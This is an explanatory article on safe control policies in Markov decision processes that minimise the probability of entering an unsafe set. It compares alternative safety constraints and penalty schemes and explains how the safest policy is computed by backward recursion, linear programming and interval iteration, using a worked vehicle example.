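# Safe control policies that minimise the probability of violating a safety constraint, and their use as reference behaviour

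## What is a safe policy in a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The model comes from the operations research of the 1950s and now underlies much of control engineering and most of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. If some situations in the model are forbidden, one can measure how dangerous a way of behaving is by the probability that it leads to one of them. The safest behaviour minimises that probability.

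Engineers can use a safe policy as a controller that steers a vehicle or robot directly, or that takes over when another controller is about to do something dangerous. Investigators can also use it as a standard after an accident, comparing what each agent did with what the safest behaviour would have been. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases each agent's "degree of responsibility" on that comparison.

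### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and the available actions may differ between states. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action.

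In a small example, a vehicle is on the Road, at the Edge of it, or Crashed. On the Road the driver can go slow or fast, and at the Edge the driver can brake or hold the wheel steady.

| State | Action | Next: Road | Next: Edge | Next: Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | slow | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Road | fast | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edge | brake | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Edge | hold | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
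| Crashed | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Braking usually returns the vehicle to the Road, but in that one step it is twice as likely as holding to end in a crash. Holding leaves the vehicle at the Edge, where it is still at risk.

A *path* is a sequence of states and actions, such as Road, fast, Edge, hold, Edge, brake, Road. The *horizon* is the number of steps considered, which is three for that path. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most general form, in which the action may depend on the whole history so far and may be chosen at random. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the rule is the same on every visit to that state.

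"Slow on the Road, brake at the Edge" is a stationary policy. "Brake at the Edge, but hold if only one step is left" depends on time. This makes sense because, with one step left, returning to the Road has no further benefit and holding is half as risky as braking.

### The unsafe set and the violation probability

The *unsafe set*, written U below, contains the states that the safety constraint forbids. Here it has one member, Crashed. With several agents, each state describes all of them at once, so the unsafe set can be large even when no single position is dangerous. Niu and colleagues give the example of four vehicles on a road with eight locations, where a joint state is unsafe if any two vehicles are in the same location. There are 4,096 possible joint states, and 2,416 of them are unsafe.

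The last row of the table makes Crashed *absorbing*, meaning that once the vehicle is there, it stays. Real cars can be towed and repaired, but for Niu and colleagues the assumption expresses the idea that a violation cannot be undone. It also makes the model simpler. If a vehicle could crash at step 3 and be back on the Road at step 10, its state at step 10 would not reveal the crash, and the model would need an extra yes/no variable to record it. With an absorbing unsafe set, as Omidi and colleagues point out, "has entered the set by step k" and "is in the set at step k" are the same event. The assumption does not change the probability of a violation, because events after the first entry cannot change whether there was one.

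The *violation probability* of a policy π, from a starting state s and over a horizon of T steps, is the chance of entering the unsafe set at any point:

$$V_T^{\pi}(s) = P^{\pi}\big(s_k \in U \text{ for some } k \in \{0, \dots, T\} \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

The *safest policy* is a policy with the lowest violation probability,

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\min_{\pi} V_T^{\pi}(s),$$

and the value that it attains, V*_T(s), is the *least achievable risk* from s.

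Suppose the vehicle is at the Edge with two steps to go, and the driver's policy is to hold. The vehicle crashes in the first step with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 it survives and stays at the Edge, where it crashes in the second step with probability 0.1, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The violation probability is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19.

Holding twice is the safest policy over two steps, so the least achievable risk is 0.19. Braking first causes a crash with probability 0.2. Otherwise the vehicle is on the Road with one step left, and no single step from the Road can end in a crash, so the total risk is 0.20, one percentage point more than holding twice. Holding first and braking second gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Listing the possibilities soon becomes impractical as the horizon grows. Backward recursion avoids this by working from the last step to the first.

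The safest policy can still crash almost one time in five. This is easy to forget because researchers use "safe" in more than one sense. Niu and colleagues call the policy that minimises the violation probability the safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if its violation probability stays below a chosen threshold, and "safety-optimal" if it attains the minimum from every state. By their definitions, holding twice is safety-optimal over two steps, but whether it is also safe depends on the threshold.

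### Minimal violation and maximal safety

Many authors, especially in control theory, state the problem the other way round and look for the policy most likely to keep the system inside a safe set, meaning every state outside U. The two problems have the same solution. On any path, either the system enters U at some step or it stays out of U at every step, so the two probabilities add up to one:

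$$P^{\pi}(s_k \notin U \text{ for all } k \le T) = 1 - P^{\pi}(s_k \in U \text{ for some } k \le T).$$

The probability of violating the constraint and the probability of staying safe sum to 1, so a policy that minimises the first maximises the second. In the worked example, the driver who holds twice stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and violates the constraint with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

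*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) writes the probability of staying safe throughout as the expected value of a product. Each step contributes a 1 if the system is in the safe set and a 0 if it is not, so a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0. Safe steps after a violation therefore cannot make up for it, whereas the usual objective in reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so later rewards can offset an early failure.

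The equivalence means that results from either literature can be used in the other. For example, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that over a finite horizon, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and time is at least as safe as any policy that uses past states or randomises its actions. If the horizon is infinite and the model has finitely many states and actions, Omidi and colleagues show that one stationary policy, which does not depend on time, is the safest from every starting state.

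Over an infinite horizon, this definition can fail to distinguish between policies. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe two cases. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that region without a violation. Otherwise, it is zero. The vehicle is an example of the second case. Even a driver who always goes slow eventually reaches the Edge, and from any position the probability of a crash within two steps is at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A crash is therefore eventually certain under every policy, and by this definition the careful driver is no safer than the reckless one. Their violation probabilities do differ over ten or a hundred steps. When every policy eventually leads to a violation, which policy is safest depends on the horizon we choose.

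### Why safety belongs to policies

Telling an agent to keep to safe states is not enough, though sorting states or actions into safe and unsafe ones would be simpler than judging whole policies. The Edge is not in the unsafe set, yet every action there carries at least a one-in-ten chance of a crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, which depends on the policy and contains the states from which that policy goes on satisfying them.

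Omidi and colleagues computed how far the two notions can come apart for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright against random pushes. The constraint allowed an angle of up to 0.3 radians and limited the speed of rotation. They divided angles and speeds into a grid of 201 by 201 states and found, for each, the best possible chance of staying within the limits forever. From some of the permitted states a good policy could stay within them with certainty. Around these lay a band of states, also permitted, from which every policy had some chance of failing. (The figures hold for the grid, and only approximately for a real rod.)

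Classifying actions as safe or unsafe, as some researchers still do, can miss risks beyond the next step. In *SafeAdapt* (2026), an action is safe if it guarantees that the next state is safe, and a policy is safe if it picks safe actions wherever unsafe ones exist. On the Road, "slow" and "fast" both pass this test because neither can cause a crash in one step, although "fast" doubles the chance of drifting to the Edge. At the Edge, neither action passes, so the test does not distinguish between them.

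*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the standard counterexample to defining safety by labelling individual states or actions. Some earlier work had done this by marking out safe regions and keeping the robot inside them. The paper considers robots that explore unknown terrain, and it calls a policy safe at level δ if a robot recalled at a random moment can still return to its starting point with probability δ. Its example is a small MDP with a starting state S, a state B and a sink E, from which there is no return. A policy that takes action a twice and then alternates between b and a is safe at level 0.8. Another policy takes a once and then repeats c forever, and it ends in the sink with probability one. Both policies begin with a in S and pass through B, so labelling that action or state unsafe would rule out the first policy, while labelling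 them safe would still allow the second.

Moldovan and Abbeel use the example to show that safety depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits, so banning c is not an adequate fix. The same is true of the vehicle. Suppose the driver may run a total risk of at most 0.2. Holding at the Edge twice carries a risk of 0.19, which is within the limit, but a third hold raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds it. Whether "hold" is acceptable therefore depends on the policy around it. Banning the action would exclude the acceptable policy, while always allowing it would let the driver hold until the car crashes.

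The counterexample depends on probabilities, so it no longer applies when the requirement is absolute. Heck and colleagues discuss *shields*, components that block or replace an agent's actions. If a bad state must never occur, a shield can guarantee safety by blocking every action that has any chance of leading there later, provided that the agent starts in a state from which the bad state can be avoided with certainty. The vehicle does not meet this condition, because even "slow" can eventually lead to a crash, so the shield would block every action. Heck and colleagues show that once some risk is tolerable, whether an action is acceptable can depend on the history. In their example, the risk limit is 0.1, and an action is acceptable in a given state only if the agent took one particular action earlier. The history matters because the state alone does not record how much of the permitted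 risk the agent has already taken.

Minimising the risk doesn't require a record of risks already run, as keeping it under a limit can, because whatever has happened so far, the safest policy makes the remaining risk as small as possible. Individual actions can therefore be labelled in a limited sense. Heck and colleagues call an action safe in a given state if taking it does not raise the least achievable risk. At the Edge with two steps to go, "hold" is safe by this definition, but the label assumes that the driver then holds again, which gives a risk of 0.19. If the driver brakes at the second step instead, the risk is 0.28.

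## Why minimise the probability of violation, and what are the alternatives?

The safest policy is chosen only to keep the system out of the unsafe set. Engineers usually want something else as well, such as a vehicle that reaches its destination, so most research treats safety as a constraint and looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to formulate this constraint. The table compares the main alternatives with the minimising definition. In it, τ is the first step at which the system is in the unsafe set U (infinite if that never happens), δ and ξ are limits that the designer chooses, c is a cost, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later events less weight.

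| Definition of safety | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimal violation | minimise $P^{\pi}(\tau \le T)$ |
| Chance constraint on the whole path | $P^{\pi}(\tau \le T) \le \delta$ |
| Chance constraint at each step | $P^{\pi}(s_k \in U) \le \delta$ for every $k \le T$ |
| Bound on expected cumulative cost | $E^{\pi}\big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k)\big] \le \xi$ |
| Bound on discounted violation probability | $E^{\pi}[\gamma^{\tau}] \le \delta$ |
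| Safety with probability one | $P^{\pi}(\tau \le T) = 0$ |

### What each limit measures

A chance constraint on the whole path limits the probability of violation, which the safest policy minimises. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) that this is generally the more meaningful limit for a task with a fixed end.

A policy can meet a limit on the probability of violation at each step and still be likely to violate the constraint at some point along the path. If a car has a 0.01 probability of being outside its lane at each step, independently of the other steps, it meets a per-step limit of 1%, but the probability that it leaves its lane at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. If instead one car in a hundred has broken steering and spends all 100 steps outside its lane, while the other 99 never leave theirs,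 the probability of violation is 0.01 both at each step and over the whole path.

Both cases are possible only if the car can recover from a violation. If U is absorbing, a limit on the risk at the last step also limits the risk over the whole path. The two risks differ again if the limit applies only to the next step of a vehicle that is still intact. At the Edge, each hold carries a risk of 0.1, which would satisfy a limit of 10%, but a driver who holds for ten steps crashes with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

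Adding up the per-step probabilities does give a whole-path guarantee, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this to replace the whole-path constraint with a limit on the average risk per step, tightened to δ/(T+1). The average has the same additive form as an ordinary reward, so standard learning algorithms can handle it. The tightened limit is cautious because the sum can be much larger than the true risk. For the cars with broken steering, the sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times the true risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid robot and a small drone under such constraints, notes that the tightened limit is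 sufficient for the whole-path constraint but not equivalent to it.

A *constrained MDP* is a Markov decision process with a bound on expected cumulative cost. If the cost is 1 on first entering U and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected cost equals the violation probability. With other costs, the bound limits an average amount of harm, and very different outcomes can have the same average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left repeatedly, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, before it goes right and stops. If total damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times. If only the expected damage must not exceed five, the policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 each time. This policy does no damage in one run out of six, and more than ten units in about 13% of runs.

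Discounting changes what counts as safe in a different way. With γ = 0.9, a crash at step 10 weighs only 0.35 as much as an immediate one, so a policy can improve its score by postponing a crash that it does not prevent. There is a natural reading of the number, though: it is the probability of a violation before a random end, if the task continues after each step with probability γ. Discounting can also weaken a guarantee. Mestres and colleagues found that it worked better in their experiments, and they derive the cost. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, their formula lets the whole-path risk rise from δ to about 1.7δ. (Learned risk estimates often carry a discounting bias too.)

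Safety with probability one is the strictest requirement in the table. *Saute RL* (2022) applies it to a cumulative cost, which must stay within a budget with probability one, and lets the policy depend on how much of the budget is left. This requirement is useless for the vehicle, because every policy carries some risk when two or more steps remain.

### What minimising gains

It may be impossible to keep the probability of violation below a chosen limit, but there is still a safest policy. With finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon, one exists because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. For continuous actions, Schmid and colleagues prove that a safest policy exists if the set of actions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action.

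The difference matters most in an emergency. At the Edge with two steps left, the least achievable risk is 0.19, so a controller with a limit of 0.15 has no permitted policy. The minimising definition still selects holding twice. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for a car passing a cyclist. If the cyclist makes an unlikely swerve, the car may have no manoeuvre that satisfies its collision limit. Engineers can program a fallback such as full braking, but it is not guaranteed to be the safest response.

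Brüdigam and colleagues also object that a limit gives the controller no reason to be safer than required. It selects the best-performing policy within the limit, even if another would cut the risk to almost nothing for a little more energy. According to Schmid and colleagues, the best-performing policy under a limit on the risk over the whole path can be a random choice, made once at the start, between two deterministic policies. Under a 10% limit, there could be a 90% chance of choosing a policy that never crashes and a 10% chance of choosing one that always crashes. They call such policies "controversial", and expect them where every safe action greatly worsens performance.

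A limit on the probability of violation from the start state also does not determine what should happen later. In *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) require a policy to respect the limit in every state, and show that a simple learning procedure can fail to settle on such a policy. In their example, an action L is acceptable if the agent takes it once and then switches to R, but too risky if the agent keeps taking L. A learner whose current policy is R evaluates L on the assumption that it will take R afterwards, so it accepts L and switches to it. It then evaluates L on the assumption that it will keep taking L, so it rejects L and switches back to R.

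### The parking problem

The minimising definition ignores the task. Suppose the driver has a third action on the Road, "park", which keeps the vehicle on the Road with probability one. A driver who starts there and parks forever never crashes, so parking is a safest policy over every horizon, even though the driver never gets anywhere.

The new action also changes the best response at the Edge. Braking once and then parking carries a total risk of 0.20, however long the horizon is. Holding is still better if only one or two steps remain, but with three steps left, the larger immediate risk of braking is worth taking to reach a safe place to stop.

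This can also happen outside toy models. Paternain and colleagues warn that large rewards for safety can produce policies "that are safe because they do not achieve the goal". Brüdigam and colleagues note that a controller built for the worst case might not let a car move until all surrounding vehicles were far enough away.

One fix is to exclude policies that never finish. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of violation, but they compare only "proper" policies, which are certain to reach a terminal state. If the vehicle had a destination, parking forever would not be a proper policy. Another fix is to make arrival the objective and return to a limit on risk. Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching a goal before the unsafe set, while keeping the probability of safety at or above a required level.

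Timing matters in Omidi and colleagues' version. In their example, an action ends the process with probability 0.1 each time the agent takes it, and a share β of those endings is unsafe. A stationary policy that ever uses the action goes on using it until the process ends, so its violation probability is β however rarely it uses the action. If β is slightly above the limit, no stationary policy may use the action. A time-dependent policy can use it for a while and then stop. Omidi and colleagues prove that the resulting difference between the two kinds of policy in the probability of reaching the goal can come arbitrarily close to one.

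Both repairs require someone to decide how much the task matters, which the original definition avoided. (Whether it would be fair to blame a driver for not parking is a separate matter.)

### When every policy eventually fails

The "park" action makes it possible to compare policies by their risk of crashing over an infinite horizon. From the Edge, braking and then parking forever carries a risk of 0.20, while holding forever leads to a crash with probability one. Without "park", every policy eventually crashes with probability one, so they all tie.

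*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a controller can keep a system in a safe set forever with positive probability only if the set contains a smaller region in which the controller can hold the system forever. For systems without a choice of action, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region from which no possible disturbance can push the system out. They assume that disturbances stay within a known bounded range and can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. If gusts of wind could be arbitrarily strong, a drone in a bounded corridor would typically have no such region.

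The safest policy is therefore to retreat to a perfect refuge and stay there, if one exists. Otherwise, we need another measure to distinguish careful driving from reckless driving. The table compares four stationary policies for a vehicle that starts on the Road and cannot park.

| Policy | Crash within 100 steps | Crash eventually | Mean steps to crash | Crashes per 1,000 steps, with instant repair |
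|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, then brake at the Edge | 62% | 100% | 105 | 9.5 |
| fast, then brake at the Edge | 84% | 100% | 55 | 18.2 |
| slow, then hold at the Edge | 98.8% | 100% | 30 | 33.3 |
| fast, then hold at the Edge | 99.97% | 100% | 20 | 50.0 |

A finite horizon is the simplest way to restore the differences, and it suits a journey with a known length. But it has to be short enough, because over 1,000 steps even the most careful of these four policies crashes with probability above 99.99%.

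Choosing a policy by its mean time to failure requires no horizon, but it can lead to the wrong choice when there is one. Starting from the Edge, a driver who brakes there and otherwise goes slowly lasts 85 steps on average, while one who holds lasts only 10. But if the journey ends in two steps, holding is safer.

The last column gives a long-run violation rate, which requires dropping the assumption that U is absorbing, since a car that stays crashed cannot crash again. Here we assume the car returns to the Road immediately after a crash, so the rate is one divided by the mean time to failure. A long-run rate suits lane departures or brief overheating better than fatal accidents. Schmid and colleagues mention a related choice, per-step limits, which engineers often use when designing for an infinite horizon because the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero.

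### Ties among the safest policies

Several policies may share the lowest risk even over a finite horizon. With one step left on the Road, "slow" and "fast" both have a risk of zero, so a driver in a hurry may as well go fast. The usual rule is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. Writing Π* for the set of safest policies and r for the reward, the rule chooses

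$$\pi^{\dagger} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^{*}} E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} r(s_k, a_k)\Big].$$

Brüdigam and colleagues build a controller on this principle. At each step it finds the control inputs that minimise the probability of coming too close to an obstacle at the next step. Among those inputs it then picks the best one for other aims, such as tracking a route or saving energy. When many inputs carry no risk, the car can drive normally. The controller minimises the probability only one step ahead because minimising it over several steps would make the controller much more conservative.

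In the running example, a driver who takes this shortcut and minimises only the next step's risk always holds at the Edge, because 0.1 is less than 0.2. Repeating that choice long enough makes a crash certain, even if the driver could have braked and parked.

Looking over the whole horizon avoids this mistake but does not solve the parking problem. The lexicographic driver uses reward only to choose between policies whose risks are exactly equal, so it accepts any loss of reward for any reduction in risk, however small. With ten steps to go and "park" available, it parks for nine steps and goes fast on the tenth. Going fast on the last step adds no risk because the model ignores whatever happens after the horizon. A designer could treat policies whose risk is within a small margin of the minimum as tied, which would let the driver move earlier. This always leaves at least one permitted policy,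 but the designer again has to choose a threshold.

### Can a penalty do the same job?

Many practitioners leave out the constraint and subtract a penalty C from the reward when the system enters the unsafe set. Over a finite horizon, without discounting, this can reproduce the lexicographic rule exactly. A policy's score is its expected reward minus C times its violation probability. With finitely many deterministic policies, there is a gap between the lowest violation probability and the next lowest. If C times this gap exceeds the largest possible difference in expected reward, the highest-scoring policy must have the lowest violation probability, and expected reward decides among policies that tie.

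Suppose the driver has two steps left on the Road, that going fast earns 2 and going slowly earns 1, and that everything else earns nothing. In every case the driver should go fast on the final step if still on the Road. The scores then depend on the first action:

- fast: 3.8 − 0.01C
- slow: 2.9 − 0.005C
- park: 2

All three options tie when the penalty C is 180. Below 180 the driver should go fast at once, and above 180 the driver should park. No penalty makes "slow" the only best choice, although a 0.5% limit on the probability of violation over the whole path would allow it.

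*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig et al., 2024) states a far stronger theorem for an infinite horizon with discounting. The agent receives its ordinary reward while it is safe and a lower reward, the penalty, once it has irreversibly broken a safety rule. The theorem requires that some safe policy lets the agent reach a desired state without a violation. According to the theorem, any penalty below the ordinary reward is then enough to ensure that the policy with the highest expected discounted reward also has the highest probability of staying safe.

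In the proof, every safe path has the same total reward, r/(1 − γ), where r is the ordinary reward, and every violating path has the total p/(1 − γ), where p is the penalty reward. Expected reward therefore increases linearly with the probability of safety. But ordinary rewards usually vary, and a violating path includes them until the violation happens.

Varying rewards alone can make the conclusion false. Suppose going fast earns 1, every other action outside Crashed earns 0, and each step that enters or stays in Crashed earns −0.1, with γ = 0.99. Parking forever is safe and worth 0. Going fast once, then braking if necessary and parking, carries a 2% risk of a crash and is worth about 0.8. The policy with the highest reward is therefore not the safest one.

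Discounting can make a crash penalty favour the policy more likely to crash, even when the ordinary reward is constant. Suppose the vehicle starts at the Edge, every safe step earns 0, every step that enters or stays in Crashed earns −1, and γ = 0.5. Braking and then parking crashes with probability 0.2 and has an expected discounted return of −0.40. Holding forever carries a 10% risk per step and so crashes with certainty, but its return is −0.36 because the crash tends to come later. A penalty a thousand times larger multiplies both returns by a thousand, so holding still scores higher. The same reversal occurs with γ = 0.99 if holding carries a risk of 0.1% per step.

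How much this damages the theorem depends on what the assumption means. If it means that some policy is certain to be safe from the starting state, and the ordinary reward is constant, the conclusion is true from that state, because only a perfectly safe policy never incurs the penalty. But the proof requires only a policy whose probability of safety is the highest possible and above zero, and the theorem fails in The Edge, which meets that condition.

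Other results give a size for the penalty under narrower conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers systems without chance, in which failure follows within H steps once it has become unavoidable. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the optimal policy always takes safe actions when the penalty satisfies

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

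For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.9 if H is 10 and about 37,600 if H is 100. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds the same exponential growth and notes that the penalty can become extremely large for a short-sighted agent. Some algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its choices random, a technique called entropy regularisation. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can then make the risk as small as the designer likes, but it does not guarantee complete safety.

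Nangue Tasse and colleagues address the harder case, in which chance may make some risk unavoidable. They drop discounting and consider tasks that must end. Their threshold depends on the longest expected time to termination, D, and on a measure of control, C̄, which is small when two policies have nearly the same chance of ending safely from every state. The reward on entering an unsafe state must be below

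$$\min\Big\{r_{\min},\; (r_{\min} - r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\bar{C}}\Big\}.$$

They illustrate the need for an extra penalty with an agent that receives a penalty of 1 for every step and can finish either in an unsafe state one step away or at a goal two steps away. Without the extra penalty, it chooses the unsafe state because that is quicker. Once the unsafe state carries a penalty of more than 2, it goes to the goal. They also state that every weaker penalty produces an unsafe policy, but this is not true in general. If the goal were one step away and the unsafe state two, the agent would choose the goal with no extra penalty.

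The threshold can be very large. If D is 100 steps, rewards range over one unit and C̄ is 0.005, the penalty has to exceed 20,000. In their experiments on a small grid with a lava pit, larger penalties also slowed the agent's learning.

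## How is the safest policy computed when the model is known?

If we know every transition probability, we can calculate the safest policy, usually with dynamic programming. This method solves the last step first, then uses each answer to solve the step before it. It works because the remaining risk depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. For example, a driver at the Edge with two steps to go faces the same choice however the vehicle got there.

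### Working backwards from the last step

With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With n steps left, the risk of an action is an average over the states it may lead to, each with n − 1 steps left and weighted by its probability. The least achievable risk is the smallest of these averages:

$$V^*_0(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in U\\ 0 & s\notin U\end{cases}\qquad V^*_n(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in U\\ \min_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{n-1}(s') & s\notin U\end{cases}$$

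The table gives the results for the vehicle without the "park" action. Each entry is the risk of taking the corresponding action now and the safest actions afterwards.

| Steps left | Road: slow | Road: fast | Edge: brake | Edge: hold | Safest action at the Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | hold |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.19 | hold |
| 3 | 0.01425 | 0.0235 | 0.204 | 0.271 | brake |
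| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0332 | 0.2114 | 0.2836 | brake |

The best action at the Edge changes from holding to braking when three steps are left. Holding causes an immediate crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the vehicle at the Edge, where the risk over the last two steps is 0.19, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. Braking causes an immediate crash with probability 0.2 but otherwise puts the vehicle on the Road, where the risk over the last two steps is 0.005, so the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.204. Braking remains the better choice for every longer horizon.

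A driver who ignored the time left would do slightly worse than the safest policy. Over three steps from the Edge, the risk is 0.208 if the driver always brakes there and 0.271 if the driver always holds. The safest policy reduces the risk to 0.204 by braking first, then holding if the vehicle has drifted back to the Edge with one step left.

The recursion considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state and the time. No other kind of policy can achieve a lower risk, because the past does not affect the remaining risk given the current state and time, and choosing at random between two actions gives an average of their risks, which is never below the smaller one. Even in this small example, a direct search over ten steps would have to compare 4¹⁰, or about a million, time-dependent policies, while the recursion calculates only 40 action values.

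### When the horizon is unlimited

Now give the driver the "park" action on the Road and let the horizon be infinite. The time left no longer matters, so the risk should satisfy a single equation in every state outside U:

$$V(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=1 \text{ on } U.$$

This equation has infinitely many solutions. Parking keeps the vehicle on the Road, so for that action the equation only requires the risk on the Road to equal itself, which is true of any number. A risk of r on the Road and 0.2 + 0.8r at the Edge is a solution for any r from 0 to 1. The correct solution is r = 0, which gives a risk of 0 on the Road and 0.2 at the Edge. But r = 1 also solves the equation, and it gives a risk of 1 everywhere, even though a parked vehicle never crashes.

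The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one. Applying the recursion repeatedly to the zero-step values, which are 0 outside U, gives the risks over one step, two steps and so on. Every non-negative solution W is at least as large as the zero-step values. The recursion preserves this order, so W is also at least as large as the risk over any number of steps, and therefore at least as large as the limit of these risks. In a model with finitely many states and actions, that limit is the infinite-horizon risk.

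One way to remove the false solutions is to find the states with zero achievable risk first. This requires only a search of the graph of possible transitions, and the sizes of the probabilities do not matter:

1. Start with all the states outside U.
2. Delete every state in which each available action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.

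From any surviving state, the agent can stay in the surviving set forever. In the example, the search deletes the Edge, because both actions there can cause a crash, and keeps the Road, because the driver can park. Without "park", it also deletes the Road, because even "slow" can lead to the Edge. No state then survives, so in a finite model every policy eventually fails.

With the value of the surviving states fixed at 0, the equation has only one solution, and a *linear program* can find it. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Here it looks for the largest values that do not exceed the risk of any action:

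$$\text{maximise } \sum_s V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\le \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\ \text{ for every } s \notin U \text{ and } a.$$

At the Edge, the two constraints are V ≤ 0.2 for braking and V ≤ 0.1 + 0.9V for holding. The second simplifies to V ≤ 1, so the answer is 0.2. If we limited the values to at most 1 but didn't fix the Road's value at 0, the program would return 1 everywhere.

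### Knowing when to stop

According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), most software for this problem uses *value iteration* because it is faster on large models. Value iteration applies the backward recursion repeatedly until the values settle, but it is hard to know when they have. For years, programs stopped when two successive rounds gave nearly the same values. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the result can then be arbitrarily wrong, however small the difference allowed between rounds.

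Value iteration can badly underestimate the risk if it stops as soon as a round changes the values very little. For example, a machine that fails with a probability of one in ten million at each step, whatever its operator does, is certain to fail over an infinite horizon. Value iteration starts from a risk of 0, and the first round raises this to 0.0000001. A program that stops when the change is less than a millionth stops here and reports almost no risk. Stopping early gives an underestimate because value iteration from 0 approaches the true risk from below.

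*Interval iteration* solves this by running the recursion twice, once from values that are certainly too low and once from values that are certainly too high. The true risk lies between the two results, so the computation can stop when they are within a chosen distance of each other. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that two groups discovered this stopping rule independently, and that all available programs had previously used stopping rules that didn't guarantee accuracy.

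The upper sequence can get stuck at a solution that is higher than the true risk. In the parking example it starts at 1 everywhere and stays there, because that also solves the equation. Kohlen and colleagues therefore first merge the regions outside U in which the agent can stay forever into a single state with a risk of 0. Once the Road has that value, the upper bound at the Edge falls from 1 to 0.2 in the first round. The lower bound rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.2, so the two meet after three rounds.

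Rounding errors could still invalidate the guarantee, because computers store most fractions only approximately. Kohlen and colleagues therefore round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They also used a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, to prove that their code produces valid bounds. They found an omission in the published pseudocode for *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), another method with guaranteed precision. Testing could easily have missed it, because it causes trouble on only one of 78 models in a standard benchmark set.

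A user can also check an answer without trusting the program that produced it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the true risk is the least solution of the recursion. If the proposed values are between 0 and 1, with 1 on the unsafe states, and applying the recursion once raises none of them, then all of them are valid upper bounds on the risk. For example, if the proposed bounds are 0 on the Road and 0.25 at the Edge, one round gives 0 and 0.2, so both bounds are correct.

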